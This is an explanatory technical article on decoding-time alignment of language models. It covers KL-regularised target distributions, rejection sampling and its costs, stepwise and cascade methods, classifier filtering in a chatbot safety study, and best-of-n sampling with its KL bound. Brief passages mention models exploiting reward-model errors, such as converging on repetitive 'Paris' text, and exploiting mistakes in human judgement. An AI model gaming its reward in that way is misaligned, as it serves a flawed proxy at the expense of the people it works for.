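# Decoding-time alignment: rejection sampling, weighted decoding and plug-and-play language models

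## What does a decoding-time method try to sample?

Decoding-time alignment refers to methods for making a language model follow a preference, such as "no insults" or "answers that people rate highly", without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. These methods change how a program draws text from the model. Rejection sampling discards unsuitable responses and draws again. Weighted decoding adds a score to each candidate word before choosing the next one, and the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) shifts the model's internal activations while it writes. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further until its weights produce the preferred behaviour.

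These methods look quite different, but we can judge them all against the same probability distribution over responses, which an ideal method would sample from exactly. Writing down that distribution requires a few basic concepts.

### Tokens, probabilities and a small example

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and whatever part of the response already exists, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To sample is to pick one token at random according to those probabilities, append it and run the model again, until it produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y1 to yT, is therefore a product:

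π0(y|x) = π0(y1|x) · π0(y2|x, y1) · … · π0(yT|x, y1, …, yT−1)

A decoding-time method starts from a fixed base model, written here as π0. Training on next-token prediction makes a model imitate its training text, and internet text contains a lot that nobody wants a model to imitate (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

The model produces one token at a time, while most preferences concern finished responses. A toy case shows the difficulty. Suppose that a model first writes the word A or the word B, each with probability 0.5, and then writes an ending. The ending is safe with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. Treat each combination as a single text, and there are four:

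| Text | Probability under π0 |
|---|---|
| A, safe ending | 0.45 |
| A, unsafe ending | 0.05 |
| B, safe ending | 0.15 |
| B, unsafe ending | 0.35 |

So 60% of what this model writes is safe. The two possible first words are equally likely and harmless in themselves, but one of them leads to unsafe text far more often.

### Scoring a response, and measuring distance

A method that steers a model needs a way to judge which responses are better. An attribute classifier estimates the probability that a text has some property, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. A reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y) that stands in for human judgement. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has picked the better one. Training increases σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where y is the preferred response, y′ is the other, and σ is the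 logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

The other tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y)/q(y) )

The sum runs over all texts y. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, because KL(p‖q) averages over texts drawn from p. It is infinite if any text has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

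### The hard target: keep only what is acceptable

Some preferences are yes-or-no. Let b(x,y) be 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The hard target keeps the base model's probabilities for acceptable responses, sets the rest to zero, and rescales:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · b(x,y) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Here it equals the share of the base model's output that is acceptable, which is 0.6 in the toy case. Dividing by Z raises the probability of "A, safe ending" from 0.45 to 0.75 and that of "B, safe ending" from 0.15 to 0.25. Conditioning on safety therefore changes the odds for the first word from even to three to one in favour of A.

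One could satisfy the same requirement in other ways, for instance by always writing "A, safe ending". Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the reason for preferring the rescaled version: of all distributions that produce only acceptable texts, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. They draw on a result from information geometry, by which any other distribution c that meets the requirement satisfies

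KL(c‖π0) = KL(c‖π*) + KL(π*‖π0)

In the toy case the last term is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and no always-safe sampler can get closer to the base model than that. The sampler that only ever writes "A, safe ending" is 0.80 nats from the base model, and the extra 0.29 equals its distance from the hard target. The base model is the source of fluency and variety, so a method that moves further from it than needed to satisfy the preference loses some of both with no benefit in return.

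### The soft target: trade reward against closeness

Most preferences are matters of degree, and a reward model scores text accordingly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the distribution that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie). They call this distribution collapse. The paper's companion post on the Alignment Forum, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model fine-tuned with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". A single mention earned the full reward, and endless different sentences would have qualified, but the model still converged on very repetitive text that named the city as often as possible.

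The standard remedy is a penalty for distance from the base model. The objective for a sampler π becomes

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The number β, the temperature, sets how much reward a given departure from the base model has to earn; a smaller β gives reward more weight. (The temperature setting that sharpens or flattens next-token probabilities in ordinary sampling is a different quantity.) Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common recipe for fine-tuning chat models, uses this same objective.

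The best possible π follows from a short calculation. Since KL(π‖π0) is itself an average over responses drawn from π, the objective is a single average:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β and write the reward as β · log exp(r(x,y)/β), which puts everything inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

The lower part of the fraction gives each response a positive weight, but the weights do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it. The result is the soft target:

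π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Replacing the weight by Z · π*(y|x) brings Z out of the average as a constant:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the soft target is the unique maximiser, and the highest value any sampler can reach is β · log Z.

### A ruler for approximations

The last line of the derivation also gives the cost of missing the target. A sampler π falls short of the maximum by

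J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*)

This is an exact equality. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use it to treat scoring well on the penalised objective and sampling from a distribution close to π* as the same goal. The equality expresses how closely a method approximates the posterior in units of reward.

In the toy case, give safe texts a reward of 1 and unsafe texts 0, and set β to 0.5. Every safe text then gets the weight exp(2), about 7.39, and every unsafe text the weight 1. Z is 0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4, or 4.83, and the safe share rises from 0.6 to 0.917. Four possible samplers compare as follows:

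| Sampler | Safe share | KL from base model (nats) | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.188 |
| Always "A, safe ending" | 1 | 0.799 | 0.601 | 0.187 |
| Hard target | 1 | 0.511 | 0.745 | 0.043 |
| Soft target | 0.917 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0 |

The collapsed sampler earns full reward but scores barely higher than no intervention, because the penalty cancels nearly all of its gain. The hard target also falls slightly short of the optimum. At this temperature, the optimal sampler still produces an unsafe text about one time in twelve, because removing the remaining unsafe texts would increase the penalty more than the reward. If that rate is unacceptable, the problem is the choice of β or the use of a soft target for safety, rather than the sampler.

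The shortfall is much harder to compute for a real model. It requires log Z, which one can only estimate, and the probability that the whole decoding procedure produces a given response, which many procedures do not provide.

When the reward is 0 or 1, lowering β moves the soft target towards the hard one. At β = 0.1, about three in 100,000 of the toy model's texts would be unsafe. Khalifa and colleagues' framework connects the two targets in another way, because it also covers requirements on averages, such as "half of all biographies should be about women", which no rule applied to one text at a time can express. The closest distribution to the base model that meets such a requirement typically has an exponential weight, like the soft target. Choosing β = 0.5 in the toy case therefore amounts to requiring a safe share of 0.917 and otherwise staying as close to the base model as possible.

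### Why call it a posterior?

Bayes' rule updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. Korbak and colleagues take the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so that π* is the posterior. In one case this is literally true. Let the reward be the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is inoffensive, and set β to 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the soft target is

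π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · p(inoffensive|x,y) / p(inoffensive|x)

which is Bayes' rule for a text about which one has learned only that it is inoffensive. If the classifier is always certain, this becomes the hard target. With a general reward model the reading is looser. Nobody has observed anything, and Korbak and colleagues have to posit an event, "the model is optimal", whose probability rises with the reward. The mathematics goes through regardless, since the derivation above never used the Bayesian story.

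They use this account to divide alignment into two steps. The first defines the distribution you want, and the second finds a way to sample from it. They call these steps modelling and inference, terms borrowed from probabilistic programming. The choice of distribution does not depend on the technique used to sample from it.

Statisticians have two broad approaches to the second step, and Korbak and colleagues match each with a way of aligning language models. Variational inference searches a family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty does this, since J(π) equals a constant minus β · KL(π‖π*), so adjusting the weights to raise J brings the model nearer to π*. Sampling-based inference produces draws that resemble draws from the posterior, without building an explicit copy of it. Korbak and colleagues place decoding-time methods in this second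 group, writing that they "boil down to simulating a posterior". Their simplest example is filtering, where the system throws away an offensive response and tries again, and they name weighted decoding and PPLM as more elaborate ones. They do not prove that weighted decoding or PPLM samples from π*, even approximately. π* is the distribution a decoding-time method should aim to sample from, but whether it does so needs checking for each method.

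The division also separates two kinds of failure, a wrong target and inaccurate sampling. In the toy case, suppose the classifier wrongly passes every ending that follows B. A perfect sampler for the resulting hard target would then write unsafe text 37% of the time, barely less than the base model's 40%. Now suppose the classifier is right, but the sampler only ever writes "A, safe ending". Every output is safe, but the sampler misses the target by 0.29 nats and produces no variety. Correcting the target requires better labels or a better classifier, which won't fix inaccurate sampling. That requires a better algorithm or more computing time, which won't correct the target.

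(A slip in the paper can confuse readers at this point. It defines b as 1 for a text that contains a curse, and the same wording recurs in Korbak's thesis. The conclusion it draws, that cursing texts get probability zero, needs the opposite, which is how Khalifa and colleagues define b and how it appears above.)

The forum post suggests that one could use a slow decoding method to test whether a target captures the preference before training a model on it. This is attractive if the decoding method samples the target accurately. If it doesn't, the experimenter can't tell whether a disappointing result is due to the target or the decoding method.

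### Is this the right thing to want?

One commenter on the forum post disagreed with this target, arguing that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, with no randomness, and that anyone who wants variety should put it into the reward. On this view, staying close to the base model is a stopgap. Another commenter replied that this requires feedback good enough to optimise hard against, and that if people cannot reliably judge complex answers, staying near existing text is an important protection against exploiting their mistakes.

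The second position seems stronger for existing reward models. Korbak and colleagues stress that a reward model is a proxy, that it can have errors that optimisation exploits, and that the judgements behind it are noisy. In two well-known studies, annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. If the reward were trustworthy, the first commenter would have a good case, which the soft target can accommodate because β can be as small as one likes. Korbak and colleagues concede, though, that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why expected reward in fine-tuning experiments grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

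### A formula is not yet a sampler

Even with the target settled, sampling from it is hard. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) calls sampling from such an unnormalised distribution over texts a challenging problem. The formula for π* makes it easy to compare the probabilities of two given responses, because Z cancels from their ratio. But Z is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 responses of just twenty tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues note that exact sampling can be computationally intractable without further information.

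In the toy case, the first word is equally likely to be A or B under the base model, but A has a probability of 75% under the hard target and 70% under the soft target with β = 0.5. This difference comes entirely from the endings, which have not been generated when the first word is chosen. A method can estimate what each first word will lead to, or it can let the base model finish and then decide whether to keep the result.

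## What does it cost to discard bad samples until a good one comes?

To sample from the hard target, a program can draw complete responses from π0 one at a time, discard the unacceptable ones, and return the first acceptable one.

The soft target needs one change, because some low-reward responses should get through. Let r_max be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can receive. The program accepts a response y with probability

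a(x,y) = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)

To do so, it picks a random number between 0 and 1 and checks whether it is below a(x,y). A response with the highest possible reward always passes, and one whose reward is lower by β passes 37% of the time. Both procedures are forms of rejection sampling, a statistical technique much older than language models. Neither needs the model's weights or token probabilities, so they also work on a model offered only as an online service.

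### Why the accepted responses follow the target

Write a(x,y) for the probability of accepting y once the model has produced it. In the hard case, this is simply b(x,y). A single draw produces y and passes with probability π0(y|x) · a(x,y), and adding this up over all responses gives the acceptance rate:

α = Σ π0(y|x) · a(x,y)

The program stops with response y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k both produces y and passes. The draws are independent, so this has probability (1 − α)^(k−1) · π0(y|x) · a(x,y). Summing over every k gives the probability of returning y:

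π0(y|x) · a(x,y) / α

Accepted samples have the distribution π0(y|x) · a(x,y) / α. In the hard case, α equals Z, so this is the hard target by definition. In the soft case, α equals Z · exp(−r_max/β), and the factor exp(−r_max/β) also appears in a(x,y), so it cancels and leaves π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z. The program therefore samples exactly from π* without computing Z.

In the toy case from the previous section, the hard version accepts 60% of draws, so it needs 1/0.6 = 1.67 draws on average. The soft version with β = 0.5 accepts every safe text and 13.5% of unsafe ones. Its acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.654, so it needs 1/0.654 = 1.53 draws on average. Of the texts it accepts, 0.6/0.654 = 91.7% are safe, which matches the soft target.

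### Coverage sets the number of draws

The expected number of draws, 1/α, is also the largest value of π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) over all responses, which Rohatgi and colleagues call a coverage coefficient. In the toy case, the hard target raises the probability of "A, safe ending" from 0.45 to 0.75, a factor of 1.67. Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to the responses the target favours, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

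*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected number of rejections as the largest value of exp(r/β), without dividing by Z. For the toy case this would be 7.39. Adding a constant to every reward would change this number, although it has no effect on the sampler.

Rejection sampling needs an expected number of draws of at least exp(KL(π*‖π0)) per accepted response, where π* is the target and π0 is the base model. The expected number of draws is at least the maximum of π*/π0, and KL(π*‖π0) is the average of log(π*/π0) over responses from the target, which cannot exceed the log of that maximum. A target 10 nats from the base model therefore needs at least 22,000 draws per response on average.

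At low β, the average number of draws needed to accept a sample depends on the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, the average never exceeds that of the hard target. With a graded reward, a low β concentrates the target on the single best response, and the average approaches one divided by that response's probability under π0. In general, the average is at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 485 million draws.

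Longer responses require more sampling. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and each token independently meets some requirement with probability 0.99. The whole response passes with probability 0.99^500, or about 1 in 152, so the model generates about 76,000 tokens on average to get one 500-token response that passes. At 1,000 tokens, about 1 response in 23,000 passes. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the coefficient for whole responses can reach 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even when the ratio at each step is at most 2.

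A cleverer algorithm that only scores finished responses would have the same problem. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that without guidance on partial responses, the computation needed to sample from such a target can grow exponentially with length. It grows polynomially if a guide scores partial responses with an error at each step that shrinks in proportion to 1/length.

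### Delays, an unknown maximum and a cap on attempts

The number of draws varies widely from request to request. The probability that a request needs more than k draws is (1 − α)^k. In the toy case with the hard target, about 1% of requests need more than five draws. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 152, half of all requests finish within 106 draws, but about one in twenty needs more than 450. Drawing many responses in parallel shortens the wait, but the program must then check them in a fixed order. If it returned whichever acceptable response finished first, it would favour short ones and no longer sample from π*.

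Rejection sampling also rules out streaming. Chat services usually display words as the model produces them, but rejection sampling can't accept or reject a response until it is complete.

The soft version also depends on r_max, which nobody knows because it is the maximum of a learned function over an astronomical number of texts. Guessing too high leaves the distribution unchanged but requires more draws. At β = 0.5, a guess that exceeds the true maximum by 1 multiplies the expected number of draws by 7.4. Guessing too low changes the distribution. With a guess of c, the formula gives an acceptance probability above 1 for every response whose reward exceeds c, so the program accepts them all. It then samples exactly from the soft target for a reward that treats all responses above c as equally good. In the toy case, a guess of 0.5 lowers the safe share from 0.917 to 0.80.

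Any deployed system also has to limit the number of draws and return something when they all fail. Suppose the toy sampler for the hard target stops after three draws and returns the last one regardless. All three fail with probability 0.4³, so 6.4% of its output is unsafe. If a prompt leads the base model to write safe text only 10% of the time, the same cap leaves 73% of the output unsafe. In the 500-token example, a cap of 100 draws would fail on about half of all requests. A cap therefore fails most often on the prompts where the base model produces the most bad samples. Returning a fixed apology instead avoids unsafe text, but π* may give that apology almost no probability.

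### Sampling within a fixed budget

A low guess for the maximum distorts the output, while a high one makes it likelier that the budget runs out. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, set out how the two errors trade off. Let N be the number of draws allowed, and let M be the guessed upper limit on π*/π0. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Earlier work that Shin and colleagues build on bounds the distance between the output and π*, up to a constant factor, by

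2 · E_M + exp(−N/M)

Clipping removes the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the base model's probability, and E_M is the amount removed. A larger M reduces the first term and increases the second. The best M depends on responses that may never appear among the N draws.

Shin and colleagues propose a method called uniform race, which doesn't require guessing M. It draws N responses, divides each weight exp(r/β) by its own random number between 0 and 1, and returns the response with the highest score. Without the random division, this would be best-of-n. The method works because a response's score reaches a given limit M exactly when ordinary rejection sampling, using that M and the same random number, would have accepted the response. They prove that the method's error is no larger than the bound for the best possible M.

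If the ratio π*/π0 never exceeds C, the error is at most (1 − 1/C)^N. For the soft target in the toy case, five draws give a safe share of 0.913 instead of 0.917. No procedure that returns one of its N draws can guarantee a smaller error across all such problems, because the target may favour a response that turns up only once in C draws. With C = 152, it takes about 700 draws to bring the bound down to 1%. Uniform race therefore does not require r_max, but it still needs many draws when coverage is poor.

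Shin and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each problem they generated a fixed pool of responses, scored them with a reward model, and defined the target over that pool, so they could compute the target exactly and measure each method's distance from it. Uniform race came closer to the target than two alternatives, one that picks a draw with probability proportional to its weight and one that spends about half the budget estimating Z before it starts rejecting. It performed about as well as rejection sampling given the pool's true maximum. At β = 0.15 and larger budgets, though, all three methods that lacked the maximum were about as accurate as the target itself, even though their distances from it visibly differed. A fixed pool also leaves out the hardest part of the real problem, since the best responses may be too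 rare to appear in any pool.

### Stopping before the response is finished

Much of the computation goes to finishing responses that have already failed. If a response must contain no banned words, the program can stop at the first one and start again from the beginning. Sampling is still exact, because the full response would have been rejected anyway. In the 500-token example, this shortens the average attempt to 99 tokens and reduces the expected total from 76,000 tokens to about 15,000.

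Redrawing only the failed token takes far fewer tokens, about 505 in total. It is also exact in this example because each token passes or fails independently of the others, but it isn't exact in general. In the toy case, a program that keeps the first word and redraws only the ending returns A and B equally often, whereas the hard target favours A by three to one. Every output is safe, but this sampler is 0.65 nats from the base model, compared with 0.51 for the hard target. It also doesn't reduce the number of redraws. Only 30% of endings pass after B, so it needs 2.2 endings on average.

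To decide step by step without this bias, a program has to know how promising each partial response is. The exact measure is the look-ahead value V, the expected weight of the finished response given the text so far. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with the true V, rejection sampling at every step is exact, and the computation it needs depends on the coverage of single steps instead of whole responses. In practice, developers can only estimate V.

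*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from such an estimate. At each step, its basic sampler draws a continuation from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where v is the estimated logarithm of V and B is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, divided by β. This samples exactly from the distribution that the estimates define. But when most continuations score far below B, the sampler rejects nearly all of them. The only general guarantee is an average of at most exp(2B) draws per step.

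Within a single step, the bound affects only speed, as long as no continuation's score exceeds it. Madhow and colleagues therefore replace B with a learned bound that depends on the partial response. They predict the typical score of the next step and add a margin, so that the actual score exceeds the total with probability at most δ. The margin comes from the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality that limits how often a random quantity rises far above its usual level. A partial response that is likely to score poorly gets a lower bound, so the program no longer wastes draws waiting for a high-scoring continuation that cannot occur.

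The first test of this method used a two-dimensional toy distribution where about one in a thousand draws from the base model earned the reward. Sampling with the learned bounds closely matched exact step-by-step rejection and took 5.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, compared with 69 times for the exact method. Both methods missed the true target because of errors in the value estimates.

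For a language test they used LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and each correct initial earned a third of the reward. Cost is again relative to one ordinary response:

| Method | Average reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.766 | 1.00 |
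| Exact steps, β = 0.5 | 0.822 | 1.56 |
| Learned bounds, β = 0.5 | 0.827 | 1.16 |
| Exact steps, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned bounds, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The saving is largest at low β, where rejection sampling takes the most computation. Madhow and colleagues also prove a bound on the total variation distance between the fast sampler and the exact one, with one term for each step. Every term is at least 2δ, and the results in the table use δ = 0.5, so the bound is at least 1. Any two distributions satisfy such a bound, so the evidence that the fast sampler is accurate in this test is the similar rewards. The theory also covers models that generate text from left to right, but the experiments do not test them.

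Li and colleagues' cascade reward sampling works on ordinary language models and needs no trained value estimate. It splits the response into short segments and scores the text so far with an ordinary reward model. A new segment begins where the language model's uncertainty about the next token rises, since uncertainty tends to be low within a phrase and higher at the start of the next one. The method always accepts a segment if the reward r exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp((r − τ)/β). The threshold rises as the response grows, because longer texts tend to score higher.

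Li and colleagues report about 70% less decoding time than existing decoding-time methods. Their system won or tied more than 90% of comparisons on usefulness and safety, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 as judges. These are good practical results, but they don't show that the method samples from π*. The threshold is set near the average reward, and the method accepts every segment above it, however good, which is the clipping described earlier. Li and colleagues write that the threshold ensures rewards no lower than τ, but their rule accepts weaker segments with some probability unless β is zero. The reward of an unfinished text can replace its look-ahead value only if it predicts how the text will end.

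A partial response's score predicts the final score better when more of the response has been written. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a simple model in which the final score is a sum of independent token scores. In this model, the correlation between the partial and final scores after a fraction f of the response is the square root of f, so it is 0.5 after a quarter of the response and 0.9 after 81%. Real scores may be more predictive. On SAT mathematics questions, the paper also found that dropping weak candidates early matched an ordinary search over several partial responses with far less computation. But that test measured correct answers, and a method can answer well while discarding many responses that sampling from the target would have kept.

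Methods that redraw segments also need a limit on retries. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes a fixed number of attempts per segment, after which the program takes the best candidate so far. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses a similar limit for each reasoning step and also limits the total number of rejections per response. Once a response reaches that total, the program accepts every later step without a check, so a response with many early rejections goes unchecked from then on, although it may well need checking most.

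### When the classifier is wrong

Rejection sampling is exact for whatever target the classifier defines, including its mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the base model's responses are bad, and that the classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. Out of 1,000 draws, the average counts are:

| | Accepted | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 | 45 |
| Acceptable | 931 | 19 |

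Five of the 936 accepted responses (0.53%) are bad, and 19 of the 64 discarded ones (30%) were acceptable. The filter removes most of the bad responses and needs only 1.07 draws here, on average, for each response it accepts.

These rates depend heavily on how common bad responses are. The filter divides the odds of a bad response by about ten, no matter how many samples the program draws. If a hostile prompt makes half of the responses bad, 9% of the accepted ones will still be bad. If only one response in a thousand is bad, 96% of the discarded ones will be acceptable. A real classifier's errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The bad text that gets through is the kind the classifier fails to recognise, and false alarms may be more common for some dialects than for others.

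Researchers cite *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) as an example of filtering, but the system it describes doesn't redraw. A classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either, the system replaces the reply with a stock apology or a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about one of 1,087 topics judged safe. The base model would almost never produce these replacements itself, so the result is not a sample from the posterior.

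The base model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues measured safety on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Separately, crowdworkers compared ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would prefer to talk to for a long time. The filtered systems in this comparison changed the subject when the classifier fired:

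| System | Safe replies under provocation | Preferred to base model | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.0% | – | – |
| With safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With classifier also trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| With classifier for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |

The gain from training on provocations supports the point about uneven errors, since a classifier that had never seen such conversations missed more of them. Lists of banned words did much worse. With them, an automatic classifier still flagged 9.1% or 7.9% of the model's replies to Reddit conversations, down from 10.0%, because the model could write offensive replies using permitted words.

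The preferences of 45% and 47% do not differ significantly from an even split, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't make the chatbot less engaging. That is reasonable for ordinary use, but the better classifier intervened in only 0.3% of ordinary replies, so the comparison shows little about how people react when it does intervene. The topic classifier intervened far more often, and people clearly preferred the base model. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because a system that combined the topic and safety classifiers changed the subject just as often but did about as well as the base model, a result Xu and colleagues could not explain.

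The safety figures also don't show how well redrawing would have worked. A change of subject is nearly always safe, but a second draw comes from the same model that gave unsafe replies to 45% of these conversations, and the classifier could miss an unsafe reply. Redrawing would also have required switching BlenderBot to random sampling, because it chose its replies by beam search, which is deterministic and would have returned the same reply again.

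## What changes when the best of a fixed number of samples is kept?

The number of samples that rejection sampling draws varies from request to request, and its soft version requires the maximum reward, r_max, which is unknown. Best-of-n avoids both problems by drawing a fixed number of responses, n, from the base model, scoring each with the reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. It also doesn't need β, all n draws can run in parallel, and it always returns a response.

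Best-of-n has no acceptance test, although people often call it rejection sampling too because it discards n − 1 responses. Whether it keeps a given response depends on the other samples, and its outputs generally do not follow π*.

### The distribution it produces

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability

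F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

This is the probability that all n draws score at most r(x,y), minus the probability that they all score below it. Only the order of the rewards matters, so doubling every reward changes the soft target but has no effect on best-of-n. Best-of-n cannot raise the probability of any response by more than a factor of n, because a response must appear among the n draws to be kept.

In the toy case, safe texts all have reward 1 and unsafe texts all have reward 0, so the program has to break ties at random. It returns an unsafe text only if all n draws are unsafe, which gives a safe share of 1 − 0.4^n. J is again the penalised objective with β = 0.5, whose highest possible value is 0.788:

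| n | Safe share | True KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.772 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.299 | 0.432 | 0.787 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.402 | 0.636 | 0.773 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.511 | 3.175 | 0.745 |

Best-of-3 comes very close to the optimum here, and larger values of n overshoot it and approach the hard target. With only two reward levels, best-of-n samples from a soft target, but the user cannot choose β freely. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 0.80 and best-of-3 to β = 0.44, and no n gives a value between them.

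With a third reward level, this match breaks down. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The table compares best-of-2 with the soft target that has the same average reward:

| Reward | Base model | Best-of-2 | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.666 |
| 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.213 |
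| 0.820 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.121 |

Best-of-2 gives a lot of extra probability to the middle response, which ranks above 75% of the base model's output but has a reward barely higher than the worst response's. The soft target gives most of the extra probability to the best response, which has a much higher reward. Both reach the same average reward, but best-of-2 is 0.084 nats from the base model and the soft target is 0.041 nats from it.

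### A KL formula that is only an upper bound

The last-but-one column of the toy table contains a formula that many papers have used as the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model:

log n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. If all possible responses are ordered by reward, sampling from the base model amounts to picking a percentile u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning the response at that position. Best-of-n picks n percentiles and keeps the largest, which has density n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is log n + (n−1) · E[log u], and the formula follows because the average of log u under this density is −1/n.

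Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and is not generally exact. The calculation measures the divergence between percentiles rather than between responses. A response with probability 0.2 covers a fifth of all percentiles, so best-of-n may move from one part of that range to another without changing the output. In their simplest example, the base model gives two answers with equal probability. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

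The gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula for n = 64 is off by at most 0.008 nats. The formula is therefore a good approximation for long, varied text, but a poor one for short answers or for a model that keeps giving the same reply. In those cases, a plot of reward against the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves the output distribution from the original model's.

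Beirami and colleagues propose another estimate of the divergence, based on the base model's probability for the selected response. This estimate never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture that, on average, it is also at least as large as the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests but has not been proven.

The gains from a larger n shrink quickly. A best-of-n response beats a fresh draw from the base model in at most n/(n+1) of comparisons under the reward model, counting a tie as half a win. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. As with rejection sampling, moving far from the base model also takes many draws, with a divergence of 10 nats requiring at least 60,000.

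### Two ways to get closer to the posterior

Soft best-of-n brings β back. It draws n responses as before, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns an ordinary sample from the base model. For a fixed β, the output approaches π* as n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining distance, KL(π*‖πn), where πn is the sampler with n draws, by

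sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. At β = 0.5 this is 1.4/n. At β = 0.1 it is about 5,500/n, so the bound guarantees a distance below 0.1 nats only from about 55,000 draws.

In the toy case with β = 0.5, soft best-of-n, which statisticians call sampling importance resampling, gives a safe share of 0.887 with five draws, compared with 0.917 for the soft target. The uniform race method from the previous section reaches 0.913, also with five draws. Shin and colleagues prove that uniform race never has a larger total variation error than soft best-of-n. When all the draws are unsafe, soft best-of-n must return an unsafe text, and it compensates too little when the draws are mixed. Uniform race favours high-weight responses more strongly in mixed batches, which removes part of this bias.

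Their analysis also casts doubt on the soft best-of-n paper's claim that a KL error proportional to 1/n is the best possible rate. In Shin and colleagues' two-outcome example, the total variation error falls as 1/n, which corresponds to a KL error that falls as 1/n². The toy case is consistent with this. With five draws, the true KL error is 0.005 nats, far below the 0.08 given by the paper's formula for two outcomes.

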